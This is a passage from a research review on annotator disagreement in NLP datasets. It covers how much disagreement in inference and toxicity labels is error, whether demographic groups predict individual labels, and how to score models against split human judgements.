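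Neither figure applies to language inference in general, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People also saw each other's reasons before they judged their own. Some may have noticed a slip, while others may have been persuaded by a colleague's reading, and the count includes both as errors. It also leaves out mistakes that people still believed were correct.

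The study also tests the common practice of treating rare labels as mistakes. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of the same items. Among the study's own labels, the 100 that those crowdworkers had chosen least often included 35 that the annotators who gave them later judged to be errors, compared with about 15 in 100 labels picked at random. Deleting all 100 rare labels would also have removed 65 that their annotators stood by.

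Other work on language inference also suggests that much of the disagreement is between people who are fairly sure of their answers. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. Plank (2022), in a keynote lecture, cited a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that examined whether judgements formed a single cluster, as they should if people were making errors around one truth. A substantial second cluster appeared for 20% of the sentence pairs, so most pairs are compatible with a single truth.

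Agreement on a label can also hide different reasons for choosing it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports this in about 13% of its dataset.

### The same test on toxic comments

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people read each Reddit comment in its thread, write down the main toxic idea it implied and answer questions about that idea. The annotators then reviewed their differing answers, corrected their errors and classified the remaining disagreements. Sometimes both answers were correct. For example, one comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey implied both that Turkish Muslims had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the annotators had picked different ideas. In other cases they still disagreed but accepted that the other reading was valid, and the researchers called these disagreements subjective.

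Error caused disagreement on 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. When asked whether the implied idea was positive, neutral or negative, annotators gave the same answer for 55% of comments and attributed disagreement on another 21% to error, so error explained nearly half of the disagreements. When asked whether the idea concerned the past, present or future, they agreed on 34% of comments and attributed disagreement on only 4% to error, or about one disagreement in sixteen.

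These figures come from 47 of the 499 English comments. The review included only comments that all three annotators already considered implicitly toxic, so it does not cover disagreements about whether a comment was toxic at all. Kappa on that question was only 0.35 across all the English comments. The annotators were also judging their own work and may have preferred to call a mistake a valid reading.

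Patterns in existing labels give weaker evidence about how much disagreement is error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyses a dataset whose annotators labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Among the disputed test posts, 42.6% split annotators only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This suggests that annotators draw the line between the two in different places, but an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would still put about a third of the two-way splits there. Some of the splits could also be mistakes, since even careful people make more of them near a boundary.

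### A model with five parts

Chew and colleagues break a label down into five parts, each of which could affect the comment "People who vote for this deserve what they get":

label ~ f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

- **Shared truth (μ):** the answer that annotators as a group are trying to give.
- **Personal deviation (δ):** one annotator thinks contempt for voters is toxic and would say so again next month.
- **Item difficulty (β):** the comment doesn't make clear whether it wishes harm on the voters, which makes it hard for everyone.
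- **Annotator tendency (ρ):** someone flags very few comments of any kind.
- **Momentary noise (σ):** someone is tired and clicks the wrong button.

The function f turns these into the probability of each label. A developer who believes in a single correct answer sets δ to zero and treats the last three parts as sources of error. If δ is large, the annotator may have meant to give the label they gave, and correcting it towards the majority would make it a less accurate record of the annotator's view.

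The researchers applied the model to the VariErr data in two ways. In the first, they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the label whose reasons had received the most approval. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, which raises a typical annotator's chance of an error from about 6% to 35%.

That result is less informative than it looks. An item counted as ambiguous if people had accepted reasons for more than one label, so the ambiguous items were bound to be those on which many labels differed from the consensus. Sentence length and the number of words the sentences shared, both measured independently of the labels, predicted almost nothing.

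They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own reason for it. This time, almost all the variation was between annotators (a variance of 1.41) rather than between items (less than 0.01). The estimates imply that a fairly self-critical annotator would reject about 21% of their own reasons and a fairly confident one about 2%.

Chew and colleagues see this as a sign that disagreement reflects stable differences between people. But someone who rejects a fifth of their own reasons may have been less careful the first time or stricter the second, and neither would mean that a different answer was true for them.

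### The diagnostic and its mixed result

Their final test asks what determines whether one annotator accepts another's reason:

log-odds of acceptance = average + author + reviewer + item + author–reviewer pair

If there is one truth and some items are simply hard, acceptance should vary mainly from item to item. If there are several truths, it should vary mainly with the people involved, and some pairs should regularly accept each other's reasons more than their general strictness would predict. The researchers estimated the variance from each source:

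| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Author–reviewer pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Author | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits the idea of several truths better, but by their own rule the result is mixed. If there were one truth, item variance should be much larger than all the other variances, but reviewer variance is larger. If there were several, author and pair variance should both be much larger than item variance, but they are much smaller.

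The largest source of variance, the reviewer, mainly reflects that some people accepted reasons more readily than others. A lenient reviewer and a strict one may understand a sentence in the same way. Pair variance is better evidence of shared interpretations, but the 16 pairs include each of the four people reviewing their own reasons, so some of that variance may come from people favouring their own work. The researchers caution that two people may also agree because they learned from the same examples or use the same shortcut.

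Four annotators are too few to estimate how much people in general differ. The data also contain no true repeats from which to measure momentary noise, because the two "trials" in the consensus analysis are two ways of scoring the same label. Language inference concerns what sentences mean, so a similar analysis of toxicity, where people's values matter more, could give quite different results.

### What discussion settles

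Schaekermann and colleagues had crowdworkers discuss their disagreements in small groups, and analysed 308 of these discussions. They counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone chose the same label afterwards. When everyone in a group attributed the disagreement to personal preference, the odds of resolving it were about one-ninth of the odds when no one did. The same comparison gave a ratio of about one-quarter for a vague definition and for contradictory evidence in the text.

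However, people gave these explanations after the discussion, and a group may have called a case subjective because it had failed to agree. Surprisingly, disagreements about sarcasm in product reviews were no harder to resolve than those about whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Knowing that a task is "subjective" therefore does little to help predict whether discussion will resolve a particular disagreement.

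Discussion exposed some real mistakes. The researchers knew the right answer for 25 of the sentences about people and places, and participants labelled these more accurately after talking about them. Participants who only reread the sentences, or who reread them and saw how their group had voted, showed no detectable improvement. Those two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small gain. Even so, it suggests that asking people again would leave many errors uncorrected, because people often need someone to point out what they overlooked.

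### One truth per group

Most datasets have no second round or discussion, so Ivey and colleagues try to separate error from real difference with a single set of labels. Their model, NUTMEG, needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, and makes these assumptions:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item.
2. Each annotator has a competence score, θ, which is how often they give their group's true label on purpose.
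3. The rest of the time they click by habit, and pick that label by chance with probability ξ.

The probability that an annotator gives their group's label is therefore:

θ + (1 − θ) × ξ

An annotator who has a competence of 0.8 and otherwise clicks randomly between two labels gives the true label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The computer is given only the annotators' labels and groups, and searches for the competence scores and true labels that best explain them. Annotators' scores fall when they disagree with their own group, but not when they disagree with people outside it.

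This could keep the model from discounting the two annotators who objected to the jokes about religion, provided the developer grouped people by religion and the two shared one. If the developer grouped people by gender instead, and the two were a man and a woman, the model would probably treat both as careless.

In the simulations, NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one truth per item. But it needed enough labels from the smaller group to recover that group's views. When the group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item recovered 92% of its views. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item recovered less than that. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little, so a small estimated difference may be noise.

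The researchers then tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of answers better than those trained on majority votes or on every individual label. For offensiveness, none of the methods did significantly better than the others. The researchers found that these groups didn't capture some differences in how people reacted, for example to swearing in an encouraging message. NUTMEG counts any such difference within a group as error.

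### Factual answers also divide annotators

*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with an official answer key. Four students scored 6,323 answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about covid, using a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each answer matched public health guidance. On the seven main questions, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.70, so the students disagreed about partly correct answers even with a marking scheme.

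The researchers attribute 33.7% of the variance to the question and 1.1% to the annotator, with 65.1% left over. They conclude that difficult questions cause the disagreement. But this is variance in the scores, which also depend on what the respondents knew. If every respondent answered one question correctly and another wrongly, the question would account for all the variance even if the annotators agreed perfectly. The figures do show that no annotator was much more generous than the others overall.

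The study's findings about the respondents also differed with the level of agreement. Urban respondents scored better than rural ones on questions with high agreement, but worse on those with medium agreement. Unclear scoring may have caused the reversal, but the two sets also contained different questions, and rural respondents may have known more about some of them.

### What share is error

When a question has a fixed answer, at least one person in every disagreement is wrong, and the task is to find out who. In language inference, annotators who reconsidered their own labels attributed up to a third of the extra labels to error, while colleagues who judged those labels attributed up to three-fifths. For the details of what a toxic comment implies, error explained between 4% and nearly half of disagreements on the questions that covered most of the comments. None of these studies measured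 how much of the disagreement over whether a comment is toxic comes from error. The share is probably smaller than in language inference, because differing values give people another reason to disagree, but this is a guess.

The evidence is still enough to reject both merging all labels and keeping them all. Merging would discard many labels that people would defend, while keeping everything would retain many that the annotators themselves would withdraw.

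A better study would have many people label the same comments for toxicity, write down their reasons, and label the comments again weeks later without having seen anyone else's answers. They would then read each other's reasons and give a final label in private. Changes between the first two rounds would show how unstable people's judgements are, and changes in the last round would show what they had overlooked or been persuaded of. Disagreements that persisted through all three rounds would be the most likely to reflect real differences in judgement, although some could still come from people misreading the guidelines and defending their misreading.

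Such a study would take about 4,100 hours in total for a hundred annotators and 500 comments, not counting the extra round. This assumes each annotator would take as long as in VariErr, about 26 hours for the first round and 15 for the second.

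## Do labels follow group identity?

A developer who reserves jury seats for women, or recruits equal numbers of Black and White annotators, assumes that annotators' identities are related to how they label. Critics who object that a majority vote erases minorities assume the same. If women and men labelled comments alike, a jury of twelve men would reach the same verdicts as a mixed one.

Studies often find differences between groups' average labels, some of them large. Yet knowing a person's age, gender, race or education usually helps researchers little in predicting that person's labels. These results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how the developer will use the labels.

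### Where groups differ

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared hate speech labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. But activists choose their cause and learn about it, so the gap may come from knowledge rather than from a trait such as gender or race. Knowledge probably also explains the gap between scholars and crowdworkers.

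Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, looked at gender, using a dataset of Wikipedia comments with ten annotators each. Women found comments slightly less toxic than men did, with scores 0.043 lower on average. They also agreed with each other a little less (0.47 against 0.49 on a chance-corrected measure). The researchers then trained ten classifiers on women's labels and ten on men's, and measured what share of the toxic comments each kind caught:

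| Labels used in training | Comments toxic by women's labels | Comments toxic by men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 43% | 47% |
| Men's | 42% | 46% |

Classifiers trained on men's labels and classifiers trained on women's labels both did worse on women's labels. If women and men had clearly different standards, each kind of classifier should have done best on labels from its own gender. Changing who supplied the training labels made a difference of only one percentage point, so a platform could not have closed the gap by hiring only women as labellers. Binns and colleagues chose gender because it gave them large, balanced samples, and they did not claim to have shown anything general about gender.

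Beliefs can be much more informative. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 US annotators to rate 15 posts. Five contained anti-Black statements, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and attitudes. The table shows what went with rating the anti-Black posts as offensive:

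| Annotator's characteristic | Association | Share of variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | about 2.5% |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

In the table, r is a correlation, and d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The shares in the last column are squared correlations, with each d first converted into a correlation. They overlap, so they can't be added up. The share for race is low partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black, and it would be about 2% with equal numbers. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 on average and White annotators 3.59. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than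 a randomly chosen White one about 58% of the time.

The figure for racist beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire and the posts covered similar topics, and people are unlikely to find a post offensive if they agree with it. For example, the questionnaire measured whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal.

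The effect of politics also changed direction with the type of post. Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated those in African American English as more racist than liberals did. Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Balancing a platform's annotators by race might therefore do very little to protect speakers of African American English, while balancing them by politics might help.

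### Large gaps on particular items

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, too few to compare groups on a single item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US annotators each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104.

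In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large such gaps usually are.

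The main analysis covered 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators in the United States and India. It tested for intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for effects of combined identities that no single identity explains. The effect of gender depended on race, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous annotators were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them, in a category that included both Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

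Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic traits mattered more than others. Expertise mattered too, since the majority of annotators disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the experts considered a conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to AI-generated images, with 1,000 prompts and a large pool of annotators from overlapping demographic groups.

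### Predicting one person's labels

Even where such gaps exist between groups, an annotator's race or gender may not reveal how that person will label a comment. Assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson and tests how much group membership helps to predict individuals' toxicity labels.

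They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators in the dataset behind jury learning. They started with the model that has a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which processed the comment before it reached the output layers of that group's members. As a control, they built the same model but shuffled people between groups at random, so that any benefit from the added layers alone would show up in both versions.

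Grouping annotators by gender did not significantly improve the model's predictions, and neither did grouping them at random. For women's labels, the macro-F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

This result is limited in scope. The original model had learned from about 22 labels per person, so it may have already picked up whatever information group identity would have added. Jury learning did show some benefit from using groups, but only compared with a classifier that predicts the same label for everyone. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect group identity to help more when the content is about those groups.

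Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested people whose labels the model had never seen. They combined five datasets, including the chatbot conversations. The combined data had 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict each label from the text alone or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the annotator, or both.

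When the annotators were familiar but the texts were new, demographic information improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification number alone. When the annotators were new, demographics hardly helped.

This was puzzling, because a real link between demographics and labels should carry over to new people. The researchers found that demographics had mostly helped with annotators whose combination of traits was unique, and brought no consistent gain for common combinations. The intimacy data contained 16 White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high school education. His traits identified him individually, so the model could learn his habits without learning anything about Pacific Islanders.

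Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare combinations of demographic traits have had more distinctive experiences, but that would not explain why the gain vanished with new annotators. Larger models might find patterns that this one missed. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

However, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding raters' identification numbers made predictions less accurate than using the text alone. In their study, race was an important predictor of disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education were not. Raters' social media use and their views on whether toxic content is a problem also improved predictions a great deal.

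### A ten-point gap

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 60% of A and 50% of B call a comment toxic, so 55% of people do overall. The best guess for a stranger's label is "toxic", which will be right 55% of the time. Someone who knows the stranger's group will be right at best 60% of the time for members of A and 50% for members of B. That still averages 55%, so knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy.

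The groups still differ. Group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in these labels, roughly the same as race in the study of anti-Black posts. This difference doesn't show up in a score that only counts correct guesses.

Now suppose that 55% of A and 45% of B call another comment toxic. The gap is again ten points, but most of A would delete the comment and most of B would keep it. Knowing an annotator's group raises the accuracy of guessing their label from 50% to 55%. A larger gap gives a larger gain. In the conversation about the lynching tree, guessing by race would have been right for 32 of the 48 Black and White annotators, while the best single guess for everyone would have been right for 25.

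A group's view also becomes clearer as more of its members are asked, because individual differences cancel out. On the second comment, a random panel of 11 people from A would vote "toxic" about 63% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 84% of the time. For B, the figures are 37% and 16%. Reserving two or three jury seats for a group therefore gives some of its members a say, but there is a good chance they won't vote as most of the group would.

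Researchers face the same problem. They would need nearly 390 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 50% on one comment. The chatbot study had 13 to 25 people from each racial group, which is unusually many but still too few to detect most ten-point gaps on a single conversation.

### Overlapping identities

Differences between groups can also cancel out when ratings are averaged across items. If women rate one picture higher than men do and another lower, the two groups' overall averages may look the same. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, found such reversals in about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults. Women gave higher average ratings than men to 76% of the images about guns, while men gave higher average ratings than women to 78% of the images about LGBTQ+ issues.

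Sirotkina trained a classifier to predict, from the image alone, whether two groups would rate it differently. The accuracy figures are for whichever outcome was harder to predict, and guessing would score about 50%:

| Groups compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 78.9% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 68.7% |
| Democratic women and Republican women | 82.0% |
| Groups that differ in a demographic trait (13 comparisons) | 50% to 58% |

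A model that also used people's other characteristics reached 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education. Sirotkina argues that researchers should therefore study overlapping identities instead of one trait at a time.

The results support this only in part. The classifier stayed close to chance on gender and education when it compared people within the same party, so politics seems to explain most of the result. Party is also closer to a belief than to a trait such as age, which fits Sap and colleagues' findings on toxicity. Sirotkina tested 112 comparisons, so some of the highest figures may be partly due to luck. Sirotkina also predicted differences between groups' averages, which is easier than predicting one person's rating.

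Studying combinations of traits also requires much more data. Sirotkina cites a rule of thumb from the statistician Andrew Gelman that detecting an interaction between two traits takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the effect of one. A requirement of 390 people per group would then rise to more than 6,000.

### Stereotypes and missing categories

A developer who infers people's labels from their group membership is stereotyping them, even if the group's average is correct. If 60% of a group call a comment toxic and the developer records "toxic" for every member, the record is wrong for the other 40%, and the developer has counted them as agreeing with the majority.

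The available categories may also omit the characteristics that explain why annotators disagree. The five datasets in the 2025 study had only age, gender, race and education in common. None of these would identify annotators who object to jokes about religion because of their faith. Other categories contain too few people. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in the 2023 study were non-binary, and the scores for their labels varied too much between tests to show whether using group information helped. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan annotators who appeared to make errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. Data on age, gender and race alone would not have revealed this.

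Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking annotators about whatever is likely to cause disagreement on the task. For toxicity, that could include their experience of abuse and their views on free speech. This is good advice for explaining labels, but using the answers to choose annotators is riskier, because it makes it easier to select people who will give a desired result. Sap and colleagues note that the makers of some hate speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal views.

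### Reasons to include people besides prediction

Whether people's answers can be predicted is a poor test of whether they should have a say, just as people keep the right to vote even if a pollster could guess their choice. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and that a trait can matter for a few items even if it makes no difference to most. Random selection can easily leave a group out when those few items are labelled. If 13% of the available annotators are Black, ten chosen at random will include no Black annotator about a quarter of the time.

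They also treat lived experience as a form of expertise, since people who have been the target of a coded insult may recognise one that others miss. This is a good reason to recruit people with that experience, but race or religion is only a rough guide to who has it. A team can test whether these annotators have recognised something the others missed by asking them to explain the insult and seeing whether the others then recognise it.

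Neither argument shows that a more representative dataset makes a system acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues cite Hoffmann's warning that including more people in a dataset can forestall calls for more radical change. They also cite Stevens and Keyes, who observe that using more representative photographs for facial recognition does not address surveillance. People the police would watch with such a system may care more about whether anyone should build it than about who labels the photographs.

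## How to score a model when people disagree

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and a developer asks five people at random and uses the majority answer as the gold label. That label will be "not toxic" about 32% of the time, and two separate panels of five would produce different labels about 43% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority view of the whole population would therefore be marked wrong on nearly a third of such comments.

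Adding annotators makes the gold label more stable. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic and 40% don't, the majority of a group of 25 annotators will choose "not toxic" about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for a group of 101. But even a stable gold label leaves out the views of the 40% who disagree, so developers who want the score to reflect those views have to compare the model with individual answers.

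### Slips and primary labels

People's answers reflect mistakes as well as opinions. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to remove the mistakes, so that developers can score a model against each person's primary label, which is the label that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times.

They start with people who labelled the same comment twice. Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p each time. Their two answers differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the share of repeated labels that differ is:

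r = 2p(1 − p)

Solving this for p gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If someone's repeated labels differ 18% of the time, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8 and p is 0.10, so they give a label other than their primary one 10% of the time.

The "toxic" labels on a comment come partly from people who meant them and partly from people who meant "not toxic" and slipped. If t is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the share s who say "toxic" on a given day is:

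s = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p

Rearranging this gives the corrected share:

t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

If each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer by a slip (p = 0.10), a 60/40 split becomes (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.625, or 62.5/37.5. A 90/10 split becomes 100/0, because slips alone would produce a 10% minority. If the formula gives a minority a share below zero, the method sets it to zero.

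The last step is to draw about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the model against all of them. A model that flags the first comment gets 62.5% of the credit for it, and a model that leaves it up gets 37.5%.

Hardly any dataset has enough repeated labels to estimate p for each person and each comment, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar splits. When people in their main dataset relabelled comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, they contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. That makes p about 0.18, and a 60/40 split becomes roughly 65/35. For datasets without repeated labels, they take p to be the error rate of singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from recommender systems that predicts one person's answers from those of people who tend to answer similarly.

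### A ceiling set by people

The main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, holds 1.8 million online comments, most with four to ten toxicity labels. The best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on it. This means the model gave a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one 95% of the time, counting ties as half.

Gordon and colleagues calculated scores for an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Its AUC would be a perfect 1.0 against gold labels, but was only 0.73 against people's primary labels. It caught only 49% of the "toxic" primary labels, because the rest came from people in the minority.

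They did the same for four other tasks, on which the oracle would also score 100% against gold labels:

| Task | Oracle's accuracy against all labels as given | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles (three options) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

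An ordinary gold standard gives a reasonable estimate of how many people would agree with the model on the last two tasks, but not on the first two.

A better model cannot raise these ceilings, because they depend only on how people's opinions are split. If 62.5% of people think a comment is toxic, no single decision about it can satisfy more than 62.5% of them. A platform can avoid this limit with personal filters. A detailed rule can also raise agreement, as it did for Röttger and colleagues' annotators, but users may still dislike the decision. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon accepts that some people will always be unhappy and asks for a better way to think about "whom you are making unhappy".

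A model can also score well below the ceiling. The researchers trained a popular toxicity classifier. Its AUC was 0.973 against gold labels and 0.726 against primary labels, and the second figure almost matched the oracle's. But only 51% of the labels on comments it flagged were "toxic", compared with 77% for the oracle, so a better model could have avoided many false alarms.

Stanford HAI describes 0.73 as the "real score" behind the reported 0.95, which overstates the result. The 0.95 is for models that give each comment a graded score, while the oracle outputs only yes or no, and that alone lowers its AUC. Suppose ten people label each of 100 comments. Nobody labels 70 of the comments toxic, four people label each of another 20 toxic, and eight people label each of the last ten toxic. An oracle that flags only the last ten matches half of the "toxic" labels and 97.6% of the "non-toxic"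 ones. For yes-or-no outputs, AUC is the average of those two rates, about 0.74. A model that scored each comment by the share of people who label it toxic would have an AUC of about 0.95 on the same labels.

Gordon and colleagues have good reason to score yes-or-no answers, because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. The score of 0.73 is a fair estimate of how well such decisions can match people's views, but it doesn't mean that a model with an AUC of 0.95 ranks comments badly.

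### What the correction assumes

The researchers tested their method on 577 Jigsaw comments that some annotators had labelled three or more times. They took each of those annotators' most frequent answer as the primary label, then checked whether the correction, given one random label per person, could recover the scores based on primary labels. It closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC, so most of the distortion from slips remained.

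One reason may be that it pools comments. Suppose comments with 90/10 splits come in two equally common kinds. On the first kind, everyone agrees and the minority labels are slips, so 18% of repeated labels differ. On the second, one person in ten has a settled objection and nobody slips. Pooling them gives r = 0.09 and p of about 0.05, so the method estimates that about 6% of people object to each comment. The true figures are 0% for the first kind and 10% for the second. The average estimate is nearly right, so the model's overall score will be too, but the developer can't tell which comments offend a settled minority.

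The estimate of p can also be wrong. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The SVD version underestimates consistency because it counts any view it can't predict as a slip. For adult content it put p at 0.23, while repeated labels put it at 0.05. On the Jigsaw data it raised the oracle's AUC from 0.73 to 0.81. The credibility result uses only the SVD estimate of p, 0.30, so the real ceiling could be much closer to 49% than to 63%.

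Small panels also make the ceiling look too high, because the oracle takes its answer from the same labels it is scored on. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic and five people label it, the majority answer will match 70% of those five labels on average, even though no answer can agree with more than 60% of people overall.

In other respects, the score may be too harsh. Someone who would call a comment toxic 55 times in 100 would probably accept either decision, but the model gets no credit for answering "not toxic" for that person. Gordon and colleagues suggest that later versions could weight each mistake by how much the person minds it. They also warn that, because everyone's label counts equally, the easiest way to raise the score is to please the largest group.

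Despite these problems, the oracle is an easy check to make before building anything. The researchers think 1,000 comments could be enough to estimate it, far fewer than a developer needs to train a good classifier.

### Scoring a predicted split

Sometimes a developer wants to predict how people's judgments will split, for instance to send the most divisive comments to human moderators. The model then predicts a soft label, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", and the score measures how far this is from the annotators' split.

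Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on soft labels, can also serve as a score, but it is hard to interpret. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 nats on a 60/40 split and 0.33 on a 90/10 split, so scores are not comparable across datasets that differ in how much people disagree. Cross-entropy also penalises errors of the same size unevenly. On a 90/10 split, a model that predicts 80% for the majority answer scores only 0.04 nats worse than a perfect one, while a model that predicts 100% scores infinitely worse because it assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave.

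Manhattan distance avoids both problems by adding up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares. Predicting 80/20 for a 90/10 split gives |0.9 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.2, predicting 100/0 also gives 0.2, and a perfect prediction gives 0. For ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance also counts how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the observed ones. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting all 2s gives a distance of 1, and predicting all 6s gives 5.

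Manhattan distance has a weakness when there are few annotators. If 90% of people would call a comment toxic, five random annotators will all say "toxic" 59% of the time. Predicting 100% toxic then gives the lowest expected distance, so an overconfident model scores better. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model predicts the true 90%. A developer with five labels per item therefore has a reason to keep using cross-entropy, despite its odd scale.

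### The 2023 competition

Researchers have compared these approaches in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe the second, in which 30 teams predicted annotators' splits on four datasets. The scores are cross-entropies, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Annotators | Items with full agreement | Best score | Baseline |
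|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 1,120 tweets about Brexit | Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| Sexism, 943 Arabic tweets | A conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| Abuse, 4,050 conversations with chatbots | Eight experts in gender studies | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| Offensive language, 10,753 tweets | More than 800 crowdworkers, five per tweet | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

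The baseline was very easy to beat because it gave the most common label with complete certainty, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. Predicting 50/50 for every item would have scored 0.69 on each dataset. Five of the 23 teams that tried the Arabic tweets did worse than that. A perfect system would have scored about 0.22 on those tweets if people disagreed as much on the test set as on the whole dataset, so even the best teams were still far from perfect.

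The overall winning team, Duxy, trained on soft labels and used one model for several tasks. But some of the weakest teams also trained on soft labels, and none of the seven best teams published a paper, so it is hard to say why some teams did better than others.

Leonardelli and colleagues also checked 14 of the best systems against majority labels. The systems gave the wrong label 46% of the time on the items that divided annotators most, but the labels for those items were themselves close to random. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive and five annotators split three to two, there is a 40% chance that the three hold the less popular view. A system that always predicted what most people think would therefore be marked wrong on 40% of such tweets.

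A predicted split also leaves out who is on which side. Whenever the two groups who labelled the Brexit tweets completely disagreed, all three immigrants saw hate and none of the other three did. A model could predict 50% for each of those tweets and get a perfect score without identifying which group saw hate.

### Scoring predictions for each person

The third competition therefore added a second task, in which systems predicted each annotator's own label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams on four new datasets. For categories, the score was the share of individual labels that the system got wrong. For ratings, it was the average distance from the person's rating as a share of the scale. The table compares a baseline that always gives the most common answer with two of the leading teams. All the scores measure error,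 and they are comparable only within a row:

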